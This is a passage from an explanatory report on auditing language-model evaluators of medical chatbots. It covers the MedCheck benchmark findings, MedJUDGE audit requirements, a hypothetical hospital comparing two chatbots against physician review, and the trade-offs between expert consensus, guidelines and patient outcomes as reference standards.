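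Vendors help write these frameworks. CHAI names Microsoft, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer among the leaders of its group on clinical decision support, alongside Mayo Clinic and MedStar Health. OpenAI also appears in CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups*. The vendors know the technology well, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass.

### What MedCheck found

An evaluator can agree perfectly with physicians and still produce a misleading score if the benchmark contains the wrong questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a checklist of 46 questions about how a benchmark was designed, built, validated and maintained.

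| Finding | Benchmarks (of 56) |
|---|---|
| Convincing analysis of whether the test covers what it claims to | 30 (54%) |
| Highly realistic clinical scenarios | 21 (38%) |
| No steps against contamination (candidates having trained on the test) | 49 (88%) |
| No test of how candidates handle uncertainty | 51 (91%) |
| No clear maintenance plan | 45 (80%) |

The lack of maintenance plans matters most for evaluators, because without someone responsible for the benchmark, no one has to check the new grader when the old one is withdrawn.

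MedCheck's method has weaknesses. A language model drafted the scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then adjusted them, so some of the draft's errors may remain. The researchers used only public material, so a benchmark would get no credit for validation its makers did not publish.

None of the 46 questions asks whether a language-model grader agrees with physicians. Chen, Yu and colleagues recommend aligning automated measures with physicians' preferences, but as the questions are worded, a benchmark could satisfy all of them with a grader that nobody had checked.

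### What the report must contain

MedJUDGE, by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, is the most detailed template for evaluators. It matches the requirements to the clinical risk. For research, one site's experts can validate the evaluator. If the evaluator affects patients indirectly, the framework calls for specialists from several sites and recalibration every quarter. If it directly informs patients' care, several institutions must validate it, outsiders must audit the bias tests, and monitoring must be continuous.

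An evaluator that ranks chatbots is hard to place on this scale. It never advises a patient, which suggests the lowest tier, but its ranking may determine the advice thousands of patients get. It seems safer to put the evaluator in the same tier as the product it helps to select.

MedJUDGE also sets numerical limits. For example, reversing the order of the answers should change scores by less than 5%. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call these limits starting points and say that they need testing on clinical tasks. Until then, a report should give the measured values as well as "pass" or "fail".

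Whatever the risk, an audit report should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The task, patients, languages and setting, and the decision that the scores will inform |
| Evaluator | The exact version, full prompt, rubric, settings and dates, all frozen before the test |
| Sampling | How the auditors chose the answers, and how many came from each candidate |
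| Physicians | Their number, specialties and experience, who paid them, and whether they marked before seeing the evaluator's verdicts |
| Agreement | Results for each criterion and each candidate family, next to the physicians' agreement with one another |
| Missed harm | How many dangerous answers the sample contained, and how many the evaluator passed |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals based on whole cases, and the margin the auditors set in advance |
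| Independence | Who paid for the audit, and who could have stopped its publication |
| Revalidation | The events after which the results no longer apply |

The candidate should be the finished product, with its instructions, safety filters and access to documents. The FDA's discussion paper also takes this approach, because a score for the underlying model may not hold for a chatbot built on it.

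The evaluator should be revalidated whenever its version, prompt or rubric changes, because any of these changes can shift the scores. It should also be revalidated before it is used on a candidate family, language or group of patients that the auditors didn't test. A change in medical guidelines should trigger revalidation too, because the evaluator may keep giving high scores to outdated advice. Setting a fixed date for revalidation also helps, in case a company changes its model without telling anyone.

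### A hospital and two chatbots

A hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages at night. It collects two chatbots' replies to 2,000 old messages and has a published evaluator mark each reply pass or fail. Chatbot A passes 81% of the time and Chatbot B 78%. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead, which accounts only for the choice of messages, is about 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so A looks better.

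The hospital then reads the evaluator's audit report. The intended use was answering adults' questions in English, but this hospital also treats children, and a fifth of its patients write in Spanish. The report gives a single kappa of 0.78, based on replies from a third chatbot. It doesn't count missed harms. The evaluator runs on a model from the company that made Chatbot A.

The audit doesn't support using the scores for this decision, although it doesn't prove them wrong. The hospital therefore asks two physicians to mark a random 200 replies from each chatbot, without seeing the product names or the evaluator's verdicts. They also mark both chatbots' replies to 300 other messages, all describing emergencies, some in Spanish and some about children. At two minutes per reply, this takes the two physicians about 67 hours in total.

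| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's pass rate, all 2,000 replies | 81% | 78% |
| Evaluator's pass rate, sample of 200 | 81% | 78% |
| Physicians' pass rate, same sample | 76% | 77% |
| Dangerous replies to 300 emergencies | 24 | 9 |
| Dangerous replies that the evaluator passed | 12 | 3 |

The evaluator overstated A's pass rate by 5 points and B's by 1 point. The corrected rates are 76% for A and 77% for B. If the evaluator and the physicians disagreed on about a tenth of the sampled replies, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 6.5 points either way, so the overall pass rates don't show which chatbot is better.

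Chatbot A gave dangerous replies to 8% of the emergencies and chatbot B to 3%, and the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points. Before choosing B, the hospital should also count needless referrals, because a chatbot could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to the emergency department.

B may still be too dangerous to use. That depends partly on what patients would do without it, a comparison that WSGR lists among the FDA's open questions. If patients can already phone a nurse at night, the hospital should have the physicians mark nurses' replies to the same 300 messages. If they would otherwise have to wait until morning, a chatbot with some errors might be an improvement.

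The evaluator passed 15 of the 33 dangerous replies, so the hospital can't rely on it to monitor B. Physicians will have to review a sample of real replies each month, and they may become less careful if B usually does well. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that people tend to scrutinise a device less as they get used to its accuracy. Adding a few replies with planted errors to the monthly sample would show whether the physicians are still paying attention.

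### Who checks the physicians?

The hospital's choice depends on two physicians whom nobody has checked. A second panel could check them, but that panel would need checking too. Genovese and colleagues describe the same problem in AI as a "recursive trust cascade", in which unverified AI systems certify one another.

Innolitics describes a method it proposed to the FDA in 2024, in which engineers and radiologists audit a language-model grader and a second model also checks it. The radiologists provide evidence that doesn't come from a language model, but the second model also needs checking because it may share the grader's gaps.

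The checking can stop when another check is unlikely to change the decision. If a second panel cleared five of A's 24 dangerous replies, A would still have about twice as many as B. But if the two chatbots had produced 12 and 9 dangerous replies, the second panel could easily reverse the order. The hospital would then need a standard for deciding which panel was right, such as expert consensus, guidelines or patient outcomes.

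**Expert consensus** can settle whether a reply meets the current standard of care, and it is the only one of the three that covers almost everything a chatbot might write, including whether a frightening diagnosis is explained kindly. For open-ended answers, the FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a qualified panel or a median clinician. These standards can be quite different. For example, the eight clinicians agreed only moderately with three senior cardiologists.

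Consensus can't reveal an error that the experts share. In the 1980s, many cardiologists prescribed drugs such as flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. They were confident this would save lives, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. Before the trial, a panel could have unanimously marked a chatbot wrong for advising against the drugs.

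**Guidelines** are public and dated, and many cite trials that anyone can read to support their advice. They can settle a dispute over a dose or a conversion factor if everyone uses the same edition. But most guidelines deal with one disease at a time. A man with chest pain and a recently bleeding ulcer falls under two guidelines, and someone has to decide how they apply to him. Expert committees write the guidelines, so where trials are lacking, a guideline is a formal statement of expert consensus.

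**Patient outcomes** don't depend on what experts believe, so the flecainide trial could show that experts were wrong. Outcomes are the best evidence of whether a chatbot helps or harms patients overall, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Suppose one chatbot causes serious harm to 1 patient in 1,000 and another to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a randomised trial would need about 23,500 patients per chatbot. Both chatbots would probably be updated before the trial finished.

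Outcomes are also a poor guide to the quality of a single reply. The advice to the man who cancels his ambulance was dangerous even if he survives. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest checking benchmark scores against real clinical data, for example by having models predict patients' outcomes from their records. This would test how well a model forecasts, but a model can correctly predict that a patient will die without being able to identify what would have saved him.

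So the hospital will have to rely mostly on consensus and use guidelines for the facts they cover. It can also easily collect some data on outcomes by checking how many patients whom Chatbot B told to stay at home came to the emergency department within three days. The count will miss anyone who went to another hospital or died at home, and some of the patients it includes will have got worse for reasons nobody could have foreseen. But if twenty such patients come in one month, physicians should reread the replies they received, even if the panel would have passed every one.
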